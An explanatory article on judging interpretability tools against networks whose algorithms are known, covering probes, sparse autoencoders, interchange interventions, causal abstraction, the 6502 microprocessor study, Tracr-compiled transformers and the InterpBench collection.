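# Tasks with known optimal algorithms as ground truth for judging interpretability tools

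## Why test interpretability tools on problems that are already solved?

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines its mechanistic branch as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. The paper repeats the researcher Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program.

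A programmer who reverse-engineers a program can sometimes check the result against the original source code, but a trained neural network has no source code. Researchers therefore use tasks with a correct procedure already known from theory, such as adding hours on a clock face, sorting a list, filtering noise out of a signal or forecasting a random process with known rules. They build or train a network that does the task, apply an interpretability tool to it, and compare the result with the ground truth, meaning whatever they know independently about the network's computation. The textbook algorithm is the procedure that theory gives for the task, together with its proof. The learned algorithm is the procedure that the trained network carries out, which may differ from the textbook algorithm.

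### Networks, and tools for reading them

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. It passes an input through a series of layers that multiply, add and apply simple nonlinear functions. The numbers it produces on the way to the output are called activations. Training starts with random weights, measures the error on a batch of examples, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many thousands of times. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights. Two training runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, and sometimes with different learned algorithms.

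Two designs matter most here. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of activations, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, handles all positions of the sequence in parallel. Every position has a running vector, the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a shared communication channel: each layer reads from the stream and adds its own output back into it. After two layers the stream at a given position therefore holds

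h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂,

where h₀ encodes the input, the a terms come from attention and the m terms from the MLP layers. Attention moves information between positions. It scores how well a "query" vector at one position matches the "key" vectors at others, turns the scores into proportions, and adds in a correspondingly weighted mix of material from those positions. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Because all these contributions simply add up, an analyst can examine them one at a time.

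The tools differ in what they look for. Some search for a circuit, the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a given task. A probe is a simple model, often a linear one, that a researcher fits to read a chosen quantity out of the activations; if it succeeds, the quantity is present there in readable form. Ablation removes or neutralises a part to see whether behaviour changes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a vector of activations x as a sum of entries from a large learned dictionary,

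x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

in which most of the coefficients z are zero. The dictionary has many more entries than x has numbers. Behind it lies the hypothesis that networks pack more concepts into a layer than the layer has neurons, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things while a well-chosen dictionary entry might stand for just one.

### How a wrong account survives

An explanation of a network can be convincing but false. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) distinguish plausible explanations, which persuade human readers, from faithful ones, which describe the mechanism accurately. They note that users often prefer plausible explanations even when misled by them.

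*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and, using a standard analysis, found brain regions that seemed to register the emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. The paper describes a similar experiment on BERT, an early language transformer, with its weights replaced by random numbers. Although this network had learned nothing, a probe on its activations predicted with nontrivial accuracy whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. This is probably because random weights still turn different words into different activations, so the probe itself can learn which words go with praise.

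Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted them to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with randomised weights. A separate language model then described each sampled dictionary entry and tried to predict from the description where the entry would be active. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the predictions scored similarly for the trained models and the randomised copies. A different measurement did distinguish them. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the randomised copies they still responded to only one word or a few.

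Comparing against a random network catches tools that find structure everywhere, but it cannot confirm that an account of the trained network is right. That requires knowing the true answer. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show how much difference this makes in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations, each a vector of 100 numbers, by adding together an average of 20 directions from a list of 3,200 that they had drawn themselves. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the vectors and gave each the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active entries. When some directions occurred far more often than others, as researchers believe happens in real models, all four SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, which would look fairly good on its own. But three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true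 directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%.

For real language models, where no such list exists, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose key parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The altered versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour. If the ordinary SAEs had missed nine-tenths of what the model represents, these scores would not have shown it.

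Intervening on a network gives stronger evidence than observing it, but it can still mislead. When a component is ablated, a redundant pathway can take over its function. The network's behaviour then stays the same, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the component played no role.

### The microprocessor

Neuroscience faced the same problem earlier. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated it in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by studying the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as if it were a brain. Enthusiasts had already photographed the silicon and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate the chip running old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". They had complete, noise-free data and could intervene on any part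 of the chip.

They also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because computer science students learn one. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit, and writes back the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

None of the standard methods recovered that hierarchy. The lesion study, the counterpart of ablation, disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, while disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. A further 186 transistors each stopped exactly one game when disabled. Each of these does some small job, such as a step of addition, that only one game happened to need while starting up, but a careless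 analyst could label some of them "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

Methods that only observe the chip did no better. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, a pattern neuroscientists would call "tuning" in a neuron. But none of the five example transistors had a direct role in setting brightness. Averaged over regions, the chip's activity showed brain-like rhythms that were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, a technique that infers influence from whether one signal helps to predict another, correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that holds results), but for *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the opposite direction. A method that compresses all the activity into six components picked out the clock signal and the switch between reading and writing memory, which are real features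 of the chip but don't explain how it processes information.

The study is limited because the games only booted, nobody played them, and the researchers relied on their own judgement rather than a score to conclude that the results fell short of understanding. Wang and Kording (2022) later added a quantitative test in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*. They disturbed each distinct transistor, recorded which others changed immediately afterwards, and used this map to grade methods that infer causes from observation alone. A transformer trained on half the chip did better on the other half than Granger causality did. Méloux and colleagues now use the same processor as one of ten simulated systems on which they test more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation.

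Jonas and Kording note in the original paper that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. For a network trained on a solved task, a textbook algorithm provides this kind of lead. It specifies the intermediates, the quantities it must compute between input and output, so the analyst knows what to look for.

### Function, algorithm, implementation

Jonas and Kording divide what a person can know about a computation into three levels, following the vision scientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio. The levels are the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. For a neural network, these become the function (which output is right for each input), the algorithm (which steps lead to that output) and the implementation (which weights and activations perform the steps).

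One way to add hours on a 12-hour clock, with the hours numbered 0 to 11, is to look up the answer in a table with 144 entries, one for every pair of hours. Another is to add the numbers and subtract 12 if the sum is 12 or more. For example, five hours after 9 o'clock is 14 − 12 = 2 o'clock. The two methods give the same answer for all 144 inputs, so no test of the answers can tell them apart. But only the second method computes the sum as an intermediate step, so only there can we change the 14 to 15 before the subtraction and get 3 instead of 2.

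The methods' outputs also differ outside the usual range. Given 15 and 20, the table has no entry, while adding the two numbers and subtracting 12 once gives 23 instead of the correct 11. People want to know the algorithm in large part because it lets them predict errors on inputs that nobody has tried.

Even knowing a network's algorithm doesn't tell us how the network implements it. A network that computes the plain sum might hold it in one neuron, spread it over many, or keep copies in two layers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows how many explanations can remain even when the function is known. The paper describes a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained on XOR, the logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An exhaustive search found 85 different circuits that each reproduced the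 function perfectly on their own, and on average about 536 consistent ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates.

### What "optimal" can mean

Textbook algorithms are often called "optimal", a word with several senses. In the strictest sense, an optimal algorithm is exact, meaning it gives the right output for every allowed input, as both clock methods do.

When data are noisy, no procedure can be exact, so the best one is the one with the least expected error under a stated kind of noise. Suppose ten thermometers measure the same room, with independent errors that follow the same bell curve around zero. Their average then has the smallest expected squared error of any unbiased estimate. If wild readings are common, the median can be more accurate, so the best procedure depends on the assumed noise as well as the task. Similarly, in forecasting, the Bayes-optimal prediction is the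 best possible forecast given the process that generated the data and everything observed so far.

A third sense concerns the number of operations. An efficient method sorts 1,000 items with roughly 10,000 pairwise comparisons, while a naive one can take up to about half a million to produce the same list.

Training aims at none of these directly. It lowers the average error over a finite set of examples and stops when the error is small enough or time runs out. A rare mistake barely changes the average, so training does not require exactness. Inputs longer than any in the training data do not enter the average, so length generalisation, which means staying correct on such inputs, needs a separate test. Least expected error is closest to the training goal, and the two can coincide with unlimited data and a large enough network, but even then the goal constrains only the outputs, not the steps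 that produce them. Training also does not reward economy, such as using fewer comparisons, because a standard transformer of fixed size does the same amount of arithmetic on every input of a given length, whatever algorithm it has learned. An algorithm that suits a processor working one step at a time may poorly suit a network that does thousands of multiplications in parallel.

### Three sources of ground truth

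Researchers can get a network whose algorithm they already know by writing the weights themselves. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates short programs into transformer weights. Méloux and colleagues use it to compile a program that ranks the items in a list by counting how many others are smaller than each one, so 30, 10, 20 becomes 2, 0, 1. Both the algorithm and its location in the network are known by construction, so a tool that reports something else is wrong. However, these weights are unusually tidy because they didn't come from training, and a tool might work on them but fail on an ordinary network, or the reverse.

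A compromise is to train the network but constrain it to follow a chosen program. The training penalises the network whenever a change to the activations at an assigned place does not alter the output as the program predicts. Rohan Gupta and colleagues built the InterpBench collection on this principle. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes its contents as more realistic transformers with known circuits. Only the checks after training show how accurately the assigned parts play their roles, and only on the inputs tested. The constraint may also have pushed the weights into forms that ordinary training would not reach.

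The remaining option is to train a network freely on a solved task and compare it with theory. Its weights form the same way as any other model's, which removes the worry about artificial construction. But theory guarantees only the function and one algorithm that computes it. Suppose a tool finds no plain sum inside a network that has learned clock addition. The tool may have missed it, or the network may reach the right hour by another route, in which case the tool is correct. Even if a probe finds the sum, the network may not use it. The probe can succeed because the sum is easy to work out from the two hours, which are both in the activations anyway, just as some transistors on the 6502 tracked the brightness of a pixel they had no part in setting.

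## How is a claim about a network's algorithm turned into a score?

Researchers score a claim about a network's algorithm in four main ways. They compare the proposed components with a known circuit, try to decode the algorithm's intermediate values from the activations, swap those values between runs, or run the proposed program in place of the network. A false claim can score high on any of these tests.

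A network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, could use a program that computes a + b and then adds c, or one that computes b + c and then adds a. As with the two clock methods, only evidence from inside the network can distinguish the two.

### Overlap with a known circuit

When researchers know the true circuit, they can score a tool by comparing the circuit it returns with the true one. Suppose a network has 20 connections, or edges, between its parts, and 6 of them belong to the circuit. A tool returns 8 edges, of which 5 are in the circuit. Its precision, the share of returned edges that are in the circuit, is 5/8, or 0.63. Its recall, the share of the circuit's edges that it returned, is 5/6, or 0.83. Its false-positive rate, the share of edges outside the circuit that it returned, is 3/14, or 0.21.

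Most tools rank the edges by importance and leave the cut-off to the user. A looser cut-off raises both recall and the false-positive rate, and plotting one against the other for every cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen true edge outranks a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the eight edges above, the area could be anywhere between 0.65 and 0.96, depending on how the tool ordered the edges on each side of the cut-off.

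On a large network, the area under the ROC curve can be high even when most of the edges a tool returns are wrong. Suppose 50 of 10,000 edges are true, and the tool finds 45 of them at a false-positive rate of 2%. It also returns 199 false edges, so fewer than one in five of the returned edges is correct.

The list of true edges can also be wrong. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that earlier evaluations relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, with no guarantee that the network used them. A network may also contain several circuits that perform the task, like the 85 in the tiny XOR network, and a tool then gets a lower score for finding one that isn't on the list. Even perfect overlap shows only where the computation happens, because the edges are the same whether the part they lead to adds its two inputs or picks the larger.

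### Reading an intermediate with a probe

A probe tests whether the algorithm's intermediate values can be predicted from the network's activations. The researcher records activations on many inputs, fits the probe on some of them and scores it on the rest. The score is usually accuracy for categories and often R² for numbers. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

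A probe can succeed on a quantity that the network never uses, as with the sum of the two clock hours. Suppose the first layer of the three-number network holds a, b and c in separate neurons, and the next layer computes b + c. A linear probe on the first layer can still predict a + b with an R² of 1, because the probe itself does the addition by giving the three neurons weights of 1, 1 and 0. It could predict a − b or 3a + 7c just as well.

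*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a copy of a language model has one extra neuron that registers whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so nothing else in the network can read it, and the copy behaves exactly like the original. A probe still reads the gender from the neuron without error.

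A probe's failure is ambiguous too, because the network may hold the quantity in a form that a simple probe can't read. A more powerful probe can read more forms, but it can also do more of the computation itself. Researchers proposed several ways to decide how powerful a probe should be, such as measuring how well it memorises, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the question was never settled. Researchers who study networks trained to simulate oscillators therefore set four criteria, which include interventions as well as probes.

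### Interchange interventions

A researcher has to change a quantity to find out whether a network uses it. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a base input, replaces the activations at one site with their values from a run on a source input, and then continues the run.

Suppose the base input is (2, 3, 4), which sums to 9, and the source input is (5, 1, 9). If the site holds a + b, the patch supplies 5 + 1 = 6, the base supplies the 4, and the output should be 10. If the site holds b + c, the patch supplies 1 + 9 = 10, the base supplies the 2, and the output should be 12. If the network does not use the site, the output stays at 9.

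One pair of inputs is not enough, however, because a site that holds only *a* would also give 12 (5 + 3 + 4). If the source is changed to (6, 1, 9), the two possibilities give different outputs.

| What the site holds | Output with source (5, 1, 9) | Output with source (6, 1, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 10 | 11 |
| b + c | 12 | 12 |
| a alone | 12 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |
| nothing the network uses | 9 | 9 |

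Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs on which the patched network gives the output that the program predicts. This score should be compared with a baseline. If the intermediate is a yes-or-no value that is the same for the base and source in half the pairs, the swap should change nothing in those pairs, so even a site that the network ignores scores 50%.

The theory behind the test is causal abstraction. A program abstracts a network if changing the network and translating the result into the program's terms always gives the same outcome as making the corresponding change in the program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express this with an equation that amounts to

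τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the program, i is a change to the network and ω(i) is the matching change to the program. The function τ translates the network's activations into values of the program's variables.

Their example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the program labels each pair "same" or "different", then checks whether the two labels match. In a network they wired by hand, two neurons compare the first pair, x₁ and x₂. One computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the other max(0, x₂ − x₁). These values are equal only when x₁ = x₂, so τ maps them to the label "same" if they are equal and "different" if they aren't.

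Trained networks rarely keep such values in separate groups of neurons. Earlier work on a network trained on the same task found no groups of neurons that held the two verdicts, but it did find the verdicts after rotating the space of activations, so that each lay along new directions that mix many neurons. A method called distributed alignment search learns this rotation by adjusting it until swapping the chosen coordinates produces the outputs that the program predicts. Researchers previously had to guess where to look, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that a wrong guess can miss structure that exists.

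*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. A stricter form of the definition therefore assigns each variable its own block of activations.

A proposed circuit can have perfect interchange accuracy and still leave out part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the proposed circuit. That node can pass every interchange test while the other two still affect the output, for example if one adds x and the other subtracts it. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patch the parts that should be irrelevant and count how often the output stays the same.

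Causal scrubbing tests both kinds of claim together. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues treat a hypothesis as a statement about which changes to a network's activations should leave its output unchanged. To test the hypothesis that a site matters only through a + b, the researcher keeps the base input (2, 3, 4) but takes the site's activations from (1, 4, 8), where a + b is also 5. The output should stay at 9. If the site holds b + c instead, the output becomes 2 + 12 = 14. The researcher makes such replacements throughout the network, and the score is the share of its performance that remains. Redwood Research, in its *Causal Scrubbing* series, applied the method to a network that classifies sequences of parentheses, among other cases.

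Scrubbing gives a perfect score to a hypothesis under which everything matters, because that hypothesis allows no replacements. One remedy is to penalise a hypothesis for each dimension of the residual stream it includes as relevant. Work on networks that find the largest number in a list goes further by weighing an explanation's error against the computation or information the explanation needs.

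Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe causal scrubbing, circuit analysis, distributed alignment search and even sparse autoencoders within a single framework, causal abstraction.

### Running the program in place of the network

The simplest replacement test runs the network and the proposed program on the same inputs and counts how often their outputs match. This count cannot distinguish between programs that compute the same function. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and the other two detect duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 transformers for each program, all at least 96% accurate, so each of the six programs matches each of the 600 networks at least 96% of the time.

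The choice of inputs can make the test even weaker. If the ten numbers are random, only about one list in 2,750 contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. A program that always answers no would match a perfect network on 99.96% of these random lists.

A network's mistakes are more useful than its correct answers for testing a claim about its algorithm. Every correct program matches the network wherever the network is right, so a program that also reproduces the network's wrong answers has much stronger support. Unusual inputs, such as longer lists, are also useful because correct programs and learned algorithms may give different outputs on them.

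Researchers can also replace just one part of the network with ordinary code. In the addition example, they could remove the layer that supposedly computes a + b, compute the sum in code, write it into the activations and run the later layers. This tests an internal step, but the later layers need the number in a particular format. Researchers often have to fit a converter to produce that format, and a flexible enough converter can compensate for a wrong program.

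Circuit research often tests a proposed circuit by keeping it and ablating everything else. Papers commonly use "faithfulness" to mean only that the network still does its task after this ablation, so a circuit that includes the whole network passes automatically.

The result also depends on what replaces the ablated activations. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only the parts in the known circuits affected the output, but other parts also affected it when they used zeros. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely accurate, but researchers also widely regard zeros as unreliable. A part may never normally produce a zero, so the network can fail because the value is unusual.

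### Controls

A score means little until researchers know what the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find.

The most common control is an untrained network with the same design, like the BERT with random weights. If a probe does equally well on it, training may not have created the quantity the probe reads. In Abdullah X's *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), for instance, untrained transformers nearly matched trained ones when the hidden states were easy to infer. The trained network may still use the quantity in such cases, since random weights can pass along useful information.

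Shuffling the labels tests how much of a score comes from the probe's own ability to fit data. The researcher keeps the activations, randomly reassigns the target values among the inputs and fits the probe again. A linear probe with 1,000 adjustable weights can usually fit 500 shuffled labels perfectly, so a high score on the examples used for fitting is not evidence that the activations encode the target values. On new examples, a probe fitted to shuffled labels should score at chance.

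Random directions provide a baseline for claims about a particular direction in the activations. If removing that direction hurts the network's performance no more than removing a random one, there is little reason to think the network depends on it.

The last control fits the probe to the raw input. In the addition example, a linear probe can recover a + b perfectly from the three input numbers, so recovering it from the activations is not evidence that the network computed it. The largest of the three numbers is a better target because no linear probe can recover it from the raw input. If a linear probe can recover it from a later layer, the network has computed at least part of it. An untrained network may also compute part of it by chance, so researchers need both controls.

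### Can any algorithm be made to fit any network?

Distributed alignment search only allows rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that without any limit, some translation will align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it, so passing the test doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that every output can be produced by some setting of each layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

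In the addition example, a complicated enough translation can determine from a patched state which base and source went into it, because no two inputs share the same activations. It can then look up the program's answer, 10 in the first example, and put the network into some state that outputs 10, even if the network never computed a + b.

Their experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. On hierarchical equality, rotations matched the trained network well in its early layers but much less well in the third, a difference that seemed to show where the network held the two verdicts. With flexible non-linear translations, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and even networks with random weights reached more than 80% interchange accuracy.

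Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of public language models, on sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other. The model has to name the recipient. Non-linear translations reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights. The 410-million-weight version started to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet the most flexible translation fitted it almost perfectly throughout training. Rotations followed the model's actual performance more closely, but the researchers say they cannot turn this into a principled argument for using rotations.

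The theorem shows only that a suitable translation exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. The learned translations failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. One of the three programs for hierarchical equality stayed near 50% even with non-linear translations, probably because these were not flexible enough.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and compare it to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough mapping, almost any physical system implements any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to call even a contrived translation an implementation in a minimal sense, because it lets people control the network in the program's terms. But they argue that such an implementation may explain little. A good explanation should predict what a network will do on untried inputs, and a translation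 unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to do so. In practice, this means fitting the translation on some numbers, names or lengths and scoring it on others. This test is useful, but it doesn't settle in advance which translations to allow.

Restricting translations to linear ones doesn't remove the problem either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. The textbook method uses an intermediate value that records whether to carry a one. Since 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not, patching the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find a site that behaves this way. A search using a slightly freer translation, which can also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates, found one.

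But those two coordinates played little part in the model's addition. When the researchers removed them, accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and for models with two random dimensions removed. The translation had joined two unrelated directions. One separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other moves the answer up or down by ten. The same technique could make the carry shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which no correct method of addition would do. It could also turn the inert gender neuron into an apparent switch between singular and plural verbs.

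Removing the coordinates isn't conclusive, because other parts of the model might compensate. The result also doesn't show that the model has no carry, because the carry could exist in a non-linear form. In an earlier exchange about a similar case, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that interventions can create an illusion by combining a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally dormant. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction doesn't by itself make an explanation false. Sutter, Yao and colleagues say the problem is joining two causally unrelated directions, whether or not either is dormant.

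### Scoring a tool

An explanation is a claim about one network, so one careful set of tests can support or refute it. But a tool produces many explanations, and one correct explanation is only weak evidence that the next is correct. Suppose a tool checks 100 networks for a + b, and half of them compute it. The tool reports a + b in 48 of the 50 networks that compute it and in 45 of the 50 that don't. Only 52% of its positive reports are right, but it would have scored 96% if it had been tested only on networks that compute a + b.

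A fair evaluation needs many networks, including some in which the right result is to find nothing or to reject the proposed algorithm. Sun and Toneva used their 600 transformers this way to test a tool that estimates whether two networks use the same algorithm, without identifying the algorithm. Pairs built from different programs test whether the tool can return a negative result. The average similarity was 0.43 between networks in the sorting group and 0.01 between a sorting network and a counting network.

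Having many networks also helps when comparing tools. Gupta and colleagues compared two circuit-finding tools across 16 networks and found a clear difference between them, though the two had seemed about equally good on a handful of tasks.

Tools also need to be compared with a baseline that uses only the raw input. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript.

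## How do tools perform on networks built to contain a known algorithm?

Writing a network's weights by hand is slow, and a fair test of a tool needs many networks, so researchers wanted a programming language that a compiler could translate into a transformer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) provided one, RASP (the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), in *Thinking Like Transformers*.

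### From a program to weights

A RASP program transforms sequences that are as long as its input. Elementwise instructions act on each item separately, for instance by testing whether a letter is x, as an MLP layer does. Two instructions together move information between positions, as attention does. *Select* compares every position with every other and marks which ones each position should read from, and *aggregate* averages the values at the marked positions. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

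These three lines compute, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x:

```
is_x     = (tokens == "x")
so_far   = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

On the input x, a, c, x, they give:

| Position | Letter | is_x | Positions selected | fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 |

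The Tracr compiler (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) turns such a program into weights. It first converts the program into a graph of operations and lists every value each operation could produce, which is possible because the vocabulary and maximum input length are fixed. It then builds an MLP block for each elementwise operation and an attention block for each select–aggregate pair. Finally, it places the blocks in layers so that each runs after the ones it depends on, reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, and fills in the weight matrices.

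The compiled version of the fraction program has a residual stream of 14 numbers per position. Twelve of them encode the input, one holds is_x and one holds the fraction. The network has two attention layers and two MLP layers, but only the middle two do anything. The first MLP layer reads the letter and writes is_x, and the second attention layer computes the average.

To make attention take a plain average, the compiler gives every selected position a score of 100 and every other position a score of 0. Attention converts scores into proportions by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. At the letter c, the three selected positions each get almost exactly a third, and the final x gets almost nothing. The weighted average of is_x is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, which the layer writes into the output dimension.

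### Circuit discovery on compiled networks

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested a tool called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) on the fraction program and a program that reverses a list. The true circuits have 10 and 15 edges, respectively. ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the activation that the edge carries, either with its value from a run on another input or with zero. If the error grows by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently.

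They compared ACDC with adapted versions of two older methods. Subnetwork probing (SP) trains a set of switches that turn off as many parts as possible while preserving the output. Head importance score for pruning (HISP) uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, to estimate how much each part matters. The areas under the ROC curve for edges were:

| Method | Fraction, values from another input | Fraction, zeros | Reversal, values from another input | Reversal, zeros |
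|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| SP | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

The researchers drew the curves as steps that give no credit between the circuits a method returned, so a score below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean the ranking was backwards. Still, changing one setting took ACDC's score from poor to perfect. The paper's main text ranks ACDC first on the reversal program when the replacement values come from another input, but HISP scores higher in the paper's table.

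Zeros probably work so well here because most activations in a compiled network are already zero, so zeroing an unused part changes nothing. Substituting values from another input can miss a part that matters, because the part may have the same values on both inputs. For example, some parts depend only on position, not on the letters. Conmy and colleagues had to scramble the position information in the other input before ACDC recovered any of these parts.

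The best setting for compiled networks worked badly on a language model. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, researchers had hand-mapped a circuit that identifies who receives something in a sentence about two people. On that circuit, switching to zeroed activations lowered ACDC's area under the ROC curve from 0.869 to 0.539. Tuning ACDC only on the compiled networks would therefore have made it worse on GPT-2, at least judged against the hand-mapped circuit.

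Newer methods find compiled circuits easily. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports perfect recovery of the same two circuits. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), another pruning method found every neuron in the compiled circuits for four string operations (copy, echo, reverse and swap). These programs are now too easy to show which of the better methods is best.

### Training a realistic network around a known circuit

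Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights, store each variable in its own dimensions, and use only a small part of the network for the task. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They trained only the matrix that maps the original stream to a narrower one, penalising wrong outputs and departures from the original layer outputs. The fraction network worked about as well with 6 numbers per position as with 14.

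A compressed sorting network also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original network's was only about 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The original network records each item's target position by putting a 1 in one of several slots, while the compressed network seems to store the position as a single number. Even this restricted training changed the implementation, so the compiler's record was no longer an exact ground truth.

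InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues' collection of more realistic networks with known circuits, uses the compiled network as a reference for training a new one. Weiss and colleagues had already tried something similar by training a transformer to match the outputs and attention patterns of a RASP program. InterpBench instead trains the new network to match the effects of interventions, using strict interchange intervention training.

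They first assign each attention head of the compiled network to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network, and each MLP layer to its counterpart. The new network has up to four heads per layer, while compiled ones usually have one or two, so some heads are left over. Each round of training uses a base input and a source input, and adjusts the weights three times:

1. The researchers choose a part of the compiled network and patch its activation from the source run into the base run. They make the same swap at the assigned part of the new network, then adjust the new network's weights to bring its output closer to the compiled network's.
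2. They choose a part of the new network that has no assigned role and patch it in the same way. This time they adjust the weights to keep the output at the correct answer for the base input.
3. They run the new network on the base input without patching and adjust the weights to reduce its ordinary error.

Suppose the base input is x, a, c, x and the source input is a, a, x, x. If the researchers patch the part that computes is_x, its values change from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 0, 1, 1, and the output should change from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2. If they patch an unassigned head, the output should stay the same.

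Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 networks in the main evaluation until each passed every test of both kinds on held-out inputs. The networks' tasks include removing repeated items, spotting spam keywords and the fraction program. InterpBench now has 86 networks. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the underlying programs, another 59 came from a collection called TracrBench, and the last network follows a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit. For the 69 networks added later, Gupta and colleagues patched about half of the unassigned parts at once so that no part could learn to act as a backup for another.

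Parts outside the intended circuit often affected the output without step 2, but with it, patching any one of them changed at most 9% of the outputs in any of the 16 networks, and almost none in most.

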